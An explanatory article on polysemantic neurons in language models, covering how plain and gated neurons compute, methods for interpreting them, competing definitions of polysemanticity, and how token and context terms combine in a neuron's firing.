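# Polysemantic neurons in language models: how one neuron can follow a main pattern and still fire on unrelated tokens

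## What a neuron in a language model computes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of it. Part of its computation runs through units called neurons, and even a modest current model has several hundred thousand of them. One old way to study such networks is to pick a single neuron and ask what it responds to. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) traces this practice back to the early 2010s, when researchers found neurons that matched recognisable concepts well. Later work kept finding polysemantic neurons, which respond to several things that seem unrelated, and researchers still disagree about how common these are and how much they matter. Much of that disagreement depends on what a neuron takes in and what it adds to the model's computation.

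The text reaches the model as tokens: words, pieces of words or symbols. At each token's position the model keeps a running vector, which is just a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019). Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. The running vector is the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a sum:

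stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The stream starts as a vector that represents the token alone. Attention then moves information between positions, so the vector at "bank" can reflect the word "river" a few places earlier. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer contains the neurons. It processes each position separately, using the same weights at every position, so a neuron gets information about earlier text only through attention. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities.

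### A plain neuron

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for the neurons in GPT-2, which are an older and simpler kind. Each neuron reads a vector x, a rescaled copy of the residual stream, and has a list of input weights w of the same length. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum, the dot product, is large when x points in roughly the same direction as w, zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions.

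The model then adds a constant b and applies a nonlinear function σ. The simplest choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero; GPT-2 uses a smoothed relative called GELU. The result is the neuron's activation a:

a = σ(w · x + b)

Finally, the model multiplies the neuron's output vector v by a and adds the product to the residual stream. Training sets w, b and v, which then stay fixed while x changes from token to token.

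In a small example, the stream has three entries instead of hundreds, x is (2, −1, 0.5), w is (1, 0, 2) and b is −1. The dot product is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, adding b gives 2, and ReLU leaves it at 2. If v is (0, 0.5, −1), the neuron adds (0, 1, −2), and the stream becomes (2, 0, −1.5). At another token, where x is (−1, 3, 0), the sum is −2, ReLU makes that 0, and the neuron adds nothing. The neuron is said to "fire" at the first token and not at the second. A ReLU neuron can add a larger or smaller positive multiple of v to the stream, or add nothing, but it can never add a negative multiple.

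### Gated neurons and their two poles

Many current models use a different kind of neuron, called SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer proposed for transformers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). He found that it worked better but had no theory of why. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use it.

A SwiGLU neuron has two lists of input weights, g for the "gate" and u for the "up" value, and its activation is a product:

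a = Swish(g · x) × (u · x)

Swish is another smooth relative of ReLU. Its output is close to its input when the input is large and positive, and close to zero when the input is large and negative. In between, it dips to a minimum of about −0.28. The up value doesn't go through such a function, so it can be large and positive or large and negative.

Suppose that at one token the gate's dot product is 3 and the up value is 2. Swish(3) is about 2.86, the activation is about 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times v to the stream. At another token the gate again comes to 3, but the up value is −2. Now the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts 5.7 times v. (Had the gate come to −6, Swish would have returned about −0.015, and the neuron would have done next to nothing in either case.)

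A gated neuron's activation can be useful whether it is positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, illustrate this with an imaginary neuron whose gate detects that a verb is due next, while its up weights and output vector both point toward the token "review". When a verb is due, the neuron pushes the residual stream further toward "review" if the stream already points that way, and further away if it points away.

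The positive and negative ends of a neuron's range are its two poles. In the "review" example, both poles relate to the same subject, but the formula doesn't require this, and some researchers count each pole as a separate unit. Nick Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, counts "neuron poles" rather than neurons in his audit, which thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*.

A neuron's activation is also positive when the Swish output and the up value are both negative. If the gate's dot product is −1, Swish returns about −0.27, and multiplying that by an up value of −4 gives an activation of about +1.1. Activations of the same sign can therefore have two quite different causes. Those produced by two negatives tend to be weak, because Swish cannot go far below zero, so they are easy to dismiss as noise.

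### What makes a neuron fire, and what the firing does

A neuron's input weights determine when it fires, and its output vector, a separate list of numbers, determines what it adds to the residual stream when it does. For example, a neuron could fire on mentions of Ireland and make the model more likely to predict "Dublin".

Gerstner and Schütze compared each neuron's input weights with its output weights in 12 models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. They call a neuron an enrichment neuron if it adds more of the direction it detects, and a depletion neuron if it removes that direction. Enrichment was more common than depletion in the early-middle layers of all 12 models, and later layers tended more toward depletion. In principle, two neurons could fire on exactly the same tokens while one strengthens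 a concept and the other erases it, so a list of the texts that activate them would not distinguish the two.

Whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on whether we look at the texts that make it fire or at the effects of its output. A neuron might fire on texts with nothing obvious in common and still have the same effect each time. It might also fire on one kind of text and have effects that vary with how later layers use its output.

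### Ways of looking at a neuron

To find out when a neuron fires, researchers usually run the model over a large body of text, record the neuron's activation at every token, and print the passages where it was strongest. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) did this for the neurons of OLMo-7B-0424, an open model with gated neurons, using 45,734 texts with more than 20 million tokens in total. They kept the sixteen strongest examples for each combination of gate sign and up sign.

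Sixteen examples out of 20 million tokens is a small sample, and it deliberately includes only the strongest firings. One neuron in the model's last layer shows how this can mislead. Its output vector points toward the word "again", and both lists of input weights point away from it. Where the gate and the up value were both positive, the two strongest firings came on "door" and on the last piece of "volcanoes", and Gerstner and Schütze could find no pattern. Where the gate was positive and the up value negative, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "later". The pattern was clear where both values were negative. In those cases "again" was often the correct next token, or at least a plausible one (after "once", for instance), and the neuron was making it more likely. These activations are much smaller than the others, so a list of the strongest firings overall would have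 left them out. This is a single neuron that Gerstner and Schütze chose to show the value of their tool, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

A histogram counts how many of a neuron's activations over ordinary text fall into each size range. It shows how often the neuron fires, whether it has both positive and negative activations, and how extreme the printed examples are. Researchers can then draw passages from the middle ranges and check whether a description that fits the top sixteen examples also fits these passages.

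We can estimate how a neuron affects the model's output without running any text through the model. Multiplying v by the unembedding matrix gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. A positive activation promotes the tokens with the highest numbers, and a negative activation suppresses them. This method assumes that the neuron writes directly to the model's output, which is roughly true in the last layer but less so in earlier ones, because later layers transform what the neuron adds.

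Even in the last layer, a list of the tokens a neuron promotes can miss what the neuron does. Stolfo and colleagues studied "entropy neurons", which have large output vectors that hardly favour any token over any other. These neurons lengthen the residual stream vector in directions that the unembedding nearly ignores. The rescaling step just before the unembedding then shrinks everything else in that vector, which spreads out the model's probabilities. The model becomes less confident, but the ranking of the tokens barely changes.

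The evidence came from ablation, which means replacing a neuron's activation with a fixed value and measuring how the output changes. Stolfo and colleagues replaced each activation a with the neuron's average ā, which changed the final vector by (ā − a) × v, and measured the change in the model's loss (its prediction error) over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the measurement with the rescaling factor held constant. The two results hardly differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but they differed greatly for six entropy neurons, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained when the factor was held constant.

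The replacement value can also be zero. This is simpler, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may put the model into states that ordinary text never produces.

Ablation can show which of a neuron's firings matter. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons at each token. Ablating the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in each pass raised the loss by 2.9 percent. They report that a neuron exerts most of its influence above the 97th percentile of its activations or below the 3rd. This gives some support to interpreting neurons from their strongest examples. However, average loss would barely change if a weak firing mattered only in rare passages.

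### Why single neurons might mean something

A single neuron may not be the right unit to study. The activations of an MLP layer form a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and a concept could in principle lie along any direction in that space. If the layer had no nonlinearity, nothing would distinguish the neurons' axes from other directions. One could rotate the activations, undo the rotation in the output weights, and get a network with different neurons that behaves identically.

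The nonlinearity rules this out because it acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two plain neurons have sums of 1 and −1 before ReLU, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The second value is now −1 instead of 0, so the layer computes something different. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes features somewhat more likely to line up with them.

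Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is") and searched for small sets of units that could sustain this behaviour while every other unit of the same kind was held at its average value. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of entries in the MLP layer's output. That output is the sum of all the neurons' output vectors, and no nonlinearity singles out its axes. They hypothesise that the neurons' privileged basis explains the gap, but the experiment does not isolate it as the cause.

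*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes nonlinear functions as "somewhat" concentrating meaning in single neurons, with some neurons remaining polysemantic. Many researchers concluded that neurons were the wrong unit of analysis, often because they suspected superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. They turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that learns to re-express a model's activations as a sum of directions from a larger set, with only a few active at once. Its training minimises the error in rebuilding the activations plus a penalty on how strongly the directions are active. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 directions on a layer of 512 neurons. They inspected the directions much as others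 had inspected neurons, by looking at the texts that activated each one and the tokens it promoted.

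## What it means for a neuron to be polysemantic

Researchers use "polysemantic" in at least three ways. It can mean that a neuron fires on texts that seem unrelated, that no short description covers its firing, or that it fires for two different concepts and affects the model's behaviour on both. A neuron can be polysemantic in one sense but not another, so a count of polysemantic neurons depends on which sense is used.

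### Three definitions

The most familiar definition depends on how the inputs look to a person. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) call a neuron polysemantic if it activates for multiple unrelated features, and monosemantic if it activates for exactly one. They define a feature as an interpretable property of the input that most people would recognise. The person reading the texts therefore has to decide what the features are and whether they are related. Gurnee and colleagues admit that it can be hard to tell one feature from a composition of several related ones. *NeuronScope* (2026), which presents a system for explaining neurons automatically, describes polysemanticity in nearly the same words.

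Under a different definition, a neuron is polysemantic if no short description predicts when it fires. To be exact, this definition needs a maximum length and a required accuracy, because a long enough list of triggers would describe any neuron. Description length is also an imperfect guide to the number of meanings. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gave two reasons why a neuron's behaviour might be impossible to describe briefly. The neuron could represent many distinct concepts, or it could represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no words for.

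The formal definition in the survey by Barez and colleagues adds a condition about effects. A neuron n is polysemantic if there are two distinct concepts, c₁ and c₂, with corresponding inputs x₁ and x₂ and token positions t₁ and t₂, such that:

- the activation of n at t₁ in x₁ and its activation at t₂ in x₂ are both large, and
- interventions on these activations influence the model behaviour associated with both concepts.

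They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, even if it has no natural human description. In their example, a neuron with one meaning is active whenever the token is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Changing its activation moves the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts.

This definition is stricter than the others because a second trigger counts only if it affects the output, but it is much looser about the two concepts, which only have to be distinct. Read literally, it would make a neuron for household pets polysemantic if the neuron promoted words about both cats and dogs, since those are distinct concepts. The definition also sets no threshold for a "large" activation.

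The definitions can conflict, as they do for one neuron in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues. They found a sparse autoencoder direction that responded to Arabic script, then searched for the neuron whose activations best matched the direction's over about 40 million examples. That neuron fires on a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of the mixture. Many of the tokens it promotes most are Russian or Korean.

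The short description "text that isn't in English" might cover most of this neuron's firing, in which case it has one meaning under the length definition. It probably has several under the definition of Barez and colleagues, since Russian and Korean are distinct concepts and the neuron appears to promote tokens of both. The evidence that it promotes them comes from the weights, which are a fair guide in a one-layer model. It is unclear whether Russian and Korean text are "unrelated". Bricken and colleagues suggest that the mixture makes sense as superposition, because a text is rarely in two languages at once.

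If a neuron responds to a concept that nobody has named, its inputs could look unrelated and fit no short description. The neuron would still have a single meaning under Barez and colleagues' definition.

Knowing when a neuron fires doesn't establish how it affects the model's behaviour. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the two separately for neurons in GPT-2 XL, using explanations that GPT-4 had written. The first test was whether a neuron fires on all and only the texts that refer to the proposed concept. The second was whether the neuron carries that concept's influence on the model's behaviour. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates on the first test and showed little causal effect on the second.

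### The examples that made the idea concrete

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, made an early count of the patterns that language-model neurons respond to. Their model had 16 layers and 65,536 neurons and was trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled ten neurons from each layer and, for each of these 160, searched every sentence of the training data for the 25 sentence beginnings on which it fired most strongly. A graduate student then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. Every neuron had at least one pattern, and the average was 3.6.

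The patterns could overlap, so an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron doesn't mean that the average neuron had 3.6 unrelated meanings. Geva and colleagues print all 25 examples for one neuron in the fifth layer. The annotator marked 21 as ending with the word "press" and four as related to the press or news. Three examples, such as "Groening told the press", are in both groups. This neuron counts as having two patterns, even though they are related.

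The method could also miss meanings. Two of the other examples for the same neuron end with "switched", but a pattern required three. Each neuron had only one annotator, so we can't tell how much a second would have agreed. The figure of 3.6 is best read as a count of recurring patterns among the strongest firings.

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues described a starker example, a neuron in their small model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. It is hard to think of a description that covers all four kinds of text and excludes most others. They compared the neuron to a classic one in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

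To rule out this sort of mixture, Bricken and colleagues put more weight on specificity than on sensitivity. A unit is specific if the proposed context is usually present when the unit is active, and sensitive if the unit is usually active when the context is present. A neuron that misses half of all Korean text could still have one meaning, but a neuron that fires on both Korean text and citations is not specific to Korean.

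How specific a neuron or direction appears depends on how strongly it must activate to count as firing. One direction for Arabic script was fairly specific. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the direction was active. However, only 25 percent of the tokens that barely activated it were in Arabic script, compared with 98 percent of those with activations above 5.

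Gurnee and colleagues came across their best-known polysemantic neuron while looking for neurons that detect compound terms, such as "prime factors" or "social security", which mean something different from their separate words. They were studying Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. For each of 21 terms, they looked for neurons that fired on the pair of words but not on either word in other combinations, and they found many that distinguished the pair from those other combinations almost perfectly.

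They then tested these neurons on a much larger body of text. One neuron in the second layer of the 70-million-parameter model fired on "factors" after "prime". It also fired on "Coven" after "International" (presumably the start of "Covenant") and on a huge variety of other short token sequences, or n-grams. The original test could not have revealed this because it compared each term only with close variants of itself.

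The neuron's strongest firings would have been misleading too. In 16 of its top 20 examples from a run over 10 billion tokens, it fired on the token "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". A researcher who looked only at those 20 could have concluded that it detects a few German words.

The same paper describes a neuron that seems to have a single meaning. Gurnee and colleagues used European Parliament documents to look for neurons that respond to the language of a passage, and found one that is active on nearly all tokens of French text and on little else. In the 70-million-parameter model, fixing a single neuron at zero raised the prediction error on French passages by 8 percent on average and barely changed the error on other text. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the same experiment raised the error on French by only 0.2 percent.

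This French neuron also fires outside French text, on French names and on other words strongly associated with France. Gurnee and colleagues take these exceptions as support for its main role, and it seems odd to call the neuron polysemantic because of them. But they stress how hard it is to prove that a neuron has only one meaning. Researchers have to define what counts as French, including whether borrowed words do, and then search billions of tokens for rare exceptions. Even then, no search of a finite body of text can fully rule out unrelated triggers, though finding a couple of clear ones is enough to show that a neuron is polysemantic.

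### What can look like polysemanticity

Some neurons fire on very different texts because they respond to an abstract concept. Geva and colleagues found one in the tenth layer of their model whose strongest examples included a woman "named as one of the team that competed", a member of an Indian delegation, and *Toy Story* in a list of recommended films. These have no topic in common, but each describes something as part of a larger group, which a list of their topics would not show.

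Gurnee and colleagues describe the same ambiguity. A neuron that fires on nearly everything a researcher expected, but also on a lot else, may be polysemantic, or it may represent a more general concept than the researcher had in mind. One of their neurons detected the titles of scientific papers very well, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles, so the neuron detects at least two kinds of titles.

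An either-or concept is a harder case because its description is a list. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) explained neurons in an image model by combining up to ten simple concepts with logical operations. A neuron that had looked like a bullring detector turned out to respond to fields in general. They judged that, in a random sample of 128 neurons, 69 percent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while the other 31 percent fired for at least some unrelated ones. The word "or" in an explanation therefore doesn't show that a neuron is polysemantic, though Mu and Andreas still had to decide by eye which combinations were meaningful.

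A neuron in the largest Pythia language model that Gurnee and colleagues studied is a similar case. It fires on every passive verb ("was written"), on neighbouring prepositions and similar words, and on past participles in certain clauses that modify a noun. Describing this pattern in plain English takes a list of three items, but they belong to closely related constructions, and a linguist might well treat them as one family.

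A neuron that responds to a conjunction fires only when two conditions hold together. Geva and colleagues found a neuron in the sixth layer whose examples all concerned the military and also ended in "base" or "bases". Its description has two parts, like a polysemantic neuron's, but each part narrows the range of text the neuron responds to.

The constant b in a plain neuron's formula can determine whether the neuron needs both of two conditions ("and") or only one ("or"). Suppose that military context and the token "base" each add 1 to the neuron's sum. If b is −1.5, either condition alone gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, while both together give 0.5, so the neuron fires only on military bases. If b is −0.5, either condition alone gives 0.5 and both give 1.5, so the neuron also fires on tank battles and on the base of a triangle, even though its input weights are the same. Examples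 of the strongest firings could look identical in the two cases, since both neurons fire most strongly on military bases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to try inputs that meet only one condition.

A neuron that responds to one concept in several languages can also look polysemantic. If it fires on "dog", "chien" and "Hund", a reader who knows only English might not notice that the words share a meaning. The neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model that fires on many non-English languages is different, because the texts it fires on don't need to share a subject. Translating a passage can help tell the two kinds apart. A neuron that responds to the concept should fire in the same places in the translation, but not on unrelated text in that language.

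A neuron that detects a single word can be mistaken for a polysemantic one when that word has two meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that most of the neurons that standard measures flag as polysemantic detect a particular word, whatever its sense.

### The trouble with "unrelated"

In all of these cases, whether the neuron is polysemantic depends on whether the things it responds to are related. Without the word "unrelated" in the definition, nearly every neuron would be polysemantic, since even the "blue" neuron responds to both "blue sky" and "blue whale". Researchers have tried to replace human judgement of relatedness with a measurement. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a method that gives each unit several descriptions and measures the cosine similarity between them. The lower the similarity, the more polysemantic the unit. In GPT-2 XL, for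 example, one unit received separate descriptions about quantities and time periods, about personal experiences or opinions, and about indefinite articles.

*NeuronScope* similarly breaks the explanations of a Llama-3.1-8B neuron's firings into small pieces and places them in a space where similar pieces lie close together. The pieces form several well-separated clusters, which is good evidence that the neuron fires on several distinguishable kinds of text. However, a neuron that responds to one abstract concept could produce similar clusters, since the sports team, the Indian delegation and *Toy Story* would probably also land far apart. Both methods measure how similar the descriptions are, so a poor description that lists topics but misses what they share can make a neuron look more polysemantic than it is.

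Whether the inputs that activate a neuron count as related depends on the concepts the observer already has. English has one word, "uncle", for a mother's brother and a father's brother, while Hindi has different words for them. A neuron that responds to both would seem to have one meaning to an English speaker, but a Hindi speaker might describe it as a mixture of two. Expertise matters too. Suppose a neuron tracks the entropy of a gas, which rises when the gas gets warmer and also when two gases mix. Someone who has never studied thermodynamics could conclude from the examples that heating and mixing have nothing in common.

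On this view, many supposedly polysemantic neurons could each represent one fairly broad idea, and a model could combine these ideas to represent narrower ones. For example, neurons for Spain, guitars and dancing could fire together whenever flamenco comes up, and flamenco might have no neuron of its own. Each of these neurons would also fire on many other kinds of text because its idea is broad, so calling it polysemantic would be misleading.

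A shared concept seems plausible for some neurons and much less so for others. A model could easily treat paper titles and section titles as the same thing, but it is harder to find a common idea behind "prime factors" and "International Coven". People are also good at finding a common theme once they have seen the examples, so they may find one that the model doesn't use. A neuron that fires on recipes and love scenes might be about bodily pleasure. With some effort, one could even say that citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text all involve an exchange between two parties.

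We can test a proposed theme by using it to predict the neuron's firing on new inputs. Suppose a neuron fires on recipes and love scenes, and the proposed theme is bodily pleasure. The neuron should then also fire on passages about hot baths and massages. If it fires only on new recipes and new love scenes, a list of those two topics is the better description. The theme has to predict firing that the list doesn't, and a theme invented to fit the examples usually won't.

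In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could predict which images would activate a neuron in an image model. They showed it the 20 images that activated the neuron most strongly, with maps of where in each image the neuron was active. GPT-5.4 then saw ten new images without maps and had to pick out the ones that would activate the neuron. Five of the ten were the next five in the neuron's ranking, and the other five were drawn at random from the bottom half. Over five runs with 100 neurons each, GPT-5.4 was right about 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

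So a judgement based on examples carries over to new inputs, at least for images. But this test was fairly easy, because it contrasted some of the neuron's strongest firings with some of its weakest. It also let GPT-5.4 name more than one visual feature, so a correct list of two unrelated triggers would have scored well. In a separate experiment, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 between two and 50 images for each neuron and asked whether the neuron had a single meaning. The share of neurons that it judged monosemantic fell as it saw more images.

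We also can't use prediction to decide how finely to divide concepts. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which is monosemantic if the concept is mammals and polysemantic if the concepts are species. If the unit also fires on horses, "mammals" describes it better than "cats and dogs". If it doesn't, we know more exactly what it responds to, but we still have to decide whether cats and dogs count as one concept or two. Dravid and colleagues conclude that monosemanticity has no fixed formal definition and treat their measurements as a way to compare groups of neurons.

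If a common theme correctly predicts new kinds of input that make a neuron fire, that is good evidence that the neuron has one meaning. Failing to find such a theme is weaker evidence that it has several, because the neuron might respond to a concept nobody has thought to test.

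## How a neuron can follow an abstract pattern and still fire on particular tokens

Many neurons have a main pattern, a description that accounts for most of their firing, but also fire on a few tokens it doesn't cover. For example, a neuron might fire throughout legal documents and also on the word "hereby" in a joke. A single sum can produce both kinds of firing, even though they can look like separate behaviours.

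### Token term and context term

In a model's first layer, the residual stream that a neuron reads is roughly the sum of two vectors. One, t, represents the current token, and the other, c, holds what attention has brought in from the surrounding text. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so for a plain neuron:

w · (t + c) + b = w · t + w · c + b

We can call w · t the token term and w · c the context term. The token term is the same every time the token occurs, while the context term depends on the text and may stay high for hundreds of tokens in a long passage on one subject. The constant b, or bias, determines how large the sum of the two terms must be for the neuron to fire.

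This description is simplified. The model rescales the stream before it reaches the neuron, so a large context vector can shrink the token term. The context term also depends partly on the current token, because attention includes the current position and the current token affects how much weight each earlier position gets.

The bigger problem is in later layers, where earlier neurons have already combined token and context in ways that a sum can't separate. If an earlier neuron fires only on "bank" in passages about rivers, the vector it adds belongs to neither the token term nor the context term. We can still average a late neuron's input over many contexts and call the result the token's contribution, but that average summarises the neuron's behaviour and isn't a separate part of its input.

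In an invented example, a first-layer neuron has a bias of −2. Legal context adds 3 to its sum, and the token "hereby" adds 3.5. On an ordinary token in a contract, the neuron fires at 3 − 2 = 1. On "hereby", it fires at 1.5 in a wedding speech and 4.5 in a contract. On an ordinary token in a recipe, the sum is −2, which ReLU turns into zero. The table shows the same neuron with a lower bias.

| Bias | Ordinary token, other text | Ordinary token, legal text | "hereby", other text | "hereby", legal text |
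|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| −3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

With a bias of −2, either term is enough to make the neuron fire. With −3.2, it fires on the word "hereby" and fires harder in contracts. With −4, it needs both the word and the context. In all three cases the strongest examples are "hereby" in legal text, so they look the same, as they did for the two invented "military base" neurons above.

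The weaker firings of the neuron with bias −2 are also hard to interpret. It fires more strongly on "hereby" in the wedding speech than on ordinary tokens in a contract. A researcher who suspects that the firing on the wedding speech is noise might count only activations above 1.2, but that would remove nearly all of the legal text and keep the wedding speech. The score for "legal text" as a description of this neuron therefore depends heavily on the threshold.

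The neuron's effect on the stream is ambiguous in the same way. It adds 1.5 times its output vector v in the wedding speech and 1.0 times v in most of the contract. Later layers can't distinguish the two situations from the neuron's output alone. They would have to use the rest of the stream, which still contains both the token's vector and the context.

Training might give "hereby" a large token term partly because the word is itself good evidence of legal text. If a document begins "I hereby", attention can add little information from context at the second word, so the token is the best clue available. The token term and the attention term would then be different kinds of evidence that the text is legal, and the neuron would arguably have a single meaning even though it sometimes fires on text that isn't legal.

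But the arithmetic is the same for an unrelated token such as "avocado". GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and only 768 entries in its stream, so a neuron's input weights can't be at right angles to every token's vector. Some tokens will add a little to the sum by accident.

In a gated neuron, the gate and the up value each have a token term and a context term, so the token can determine whether the neuron fires while the context determines the sign of its activation. Suppose the gate's sum is 3 on the token "charge" and −3 on everything else, while the up value is 2 in legal text and −2 in physics text. On "charge", the activation is about 5.7 in a court report and about −5.7 in a physics lesson, so its sign distinguishes the word's two meanings. On other tokens the activation stays within 0.3 of zero, so the neuron fires only on "charge".

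### Neurons driven by the token, the context or both

In some GPT-2 neurons, the token term accounts for nearly all of the activation. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) describes neurons that fire most strongly on a single letter and second most strongly on tokens that begin with that letter. Such a neuron might fire strongly on "j" alone and less strongly on "jump" or "John".

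The model receives "jump" as a single token with one vector, without its individual letters, so the neuron can respond to the spelling only if training has given tokens that start with "j" something in common. Someone who saw only the strongest firings would call this neuron a detector for the letter "j" and might then take the weaker firings on "jump" and "John" for strays. That description is too narrow, because "starts with j" covers all of these firings.

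At the other extreme are neurons that respond to the general character of a passage. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, worked out how the context term of such neurons arises in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Attention consists of separate units called heads. At each token, a head gives a weight to every position so far, with the weights adding up to 1, and adds a weighted average of vectors from those positions to the stream. To a good approximation, the weight on position i has this form:

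weight on i = pᵢ × qᵢ / D

Here pᵢ depends on how far back the position is, qᵢ depends on the token there, and D is the sum of p × q over all positions, so the weights add up to 1.

D is what makes a head hard to analyse, because it depends on the whole text at once. But some heads spread their attention widely and care little about which tokens they find. For those heads, D is an average over hundreds of tokens, and it comes out at much the same value from one text to the next, just as the average of many dice rolls does. Gibson therefore took the values of D from a single "calibration text" and treated them as constants. With six of these heads combined, the context term becomes a plain weighted sum over the surrounding tokens:

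context term ≈ p₁ s(x₁) + p₂ s(x₂) + … + pₙ s(xₙ)

In this formula, x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the text, and s gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed score for the neuron. A researcher can get these scores from the model's weights and see which tokens raise or lower the neuron's activation, even if the neuron never fired on the calibration text.

One neuron this method found, number 704, separates Commonwealth English from American English. The highest-scoring tokens include "UK", "favour", "Labour", "programme" and "BBC", and the lowest-scoring include "program", "mom", "color" and "Texas". Each position gets only a small share of the attention, so one "colour" in a long American article would have little effect, but a page of British spellings and place names adds up. The pattern is abstract in that it doesn't depend on any particular word.

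The list of high scores also includes "Isis", which looks out of place. It is probably there because British newspapers often write the militant group's name that way, while American ones write "ISIS". A reader who didn't know this could mistake "Isis" for an unrelated trigger.

Gibson's approximate attention patterns put about 5 percent of the attention in the wrong places, which should matter little for neurons that add up many small contributions. The constant-D assumption is weaker for heads that attend more to common words such as "the" and "of", and program code produced the clearest outliers. Gibson also fixed the current token as "the", at a position halfway through GPT-2's maximum text length. That isolates the context term, but the scores don't show whether neuron 704 also has strong token terms, such as one that would make it fire on "colour" in an American text.

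Some neurons need both terms, the token and the context, to fire. Tigges and colleagues describe one that fires on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the phrase refers to wealth inequality. A percent sign in a weather forecast has the token without the context, and an ordinary word in an article about billionaires has the context without the token, so neither should be enough to make the neuron fire. This corresponds to the last row of the table above, where only the combination overcomes the bias.

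### When two firings share only a word

Words with two meanings let us compare the influence of token and context directly. In "the bank raised its rates" and "the bank was muddy", the token "bank" is the same but the context differs. A neuron that fires on both can look polysemantic. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (April 2026), Iyad Ait Hou and Rebecca Hwa asked how much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that simply detect a word.

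They compared pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. With the word "plant", the four kinds of pair could look like this:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "plant" (factory) and "plant" (factory) | "plant" (factory) and "plant" (greenery) |
| Different word | "plant" (factory) and "works" (factory) | "plant" (factory) and "sonata" |

The sentences came from SemCor, a collection of 1960s text in which people had labelled each word with its meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa chose 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different meanings and at least five sentences for each meaning. They left out very common verbs such as "get" and "make", whose many dictionary senses are mostly grammatical. For each sentence, they recorded the activations of all the neurons in a layer at the chosen word, then measured the cosine similarity between the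 activations for the two sentences in a pair.

They did this in nine models, from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to Llama 2, with 70 billion. In every model, two sentences that shared a word but not its meaning produced more similar activations, on average, than two sentences that shared a meaning but not a word. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the shared word and 0.076 for the shared meaning. The synonym comparison covered only 251 of the words, because the others had no synonym with enough sentences. Verbs made up a larger share of these 251 words than of the rest (69 percent versus 50 percent), but the drop in similarity when a shared word changed its meaning did not differ significantly between the two groups.

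To express the size of the effect, Ait Hou and Hwa defined a lexical ratio:

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) ÷ (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

Each phrase stands for the average similarity of that kind of pair. Suppose that sharing a word adds F to the similarity, sharing a meaning adds M, and the two effects add up. They found little interaction between the two effects, so this is a fair approximation. Then R = (F − M) ÷ (F + M). A ratio of 0 means that word and meaning matter equally, and 0.5 means that the word matters three times as much, so R is not quite the share of similarity that comes from the word.

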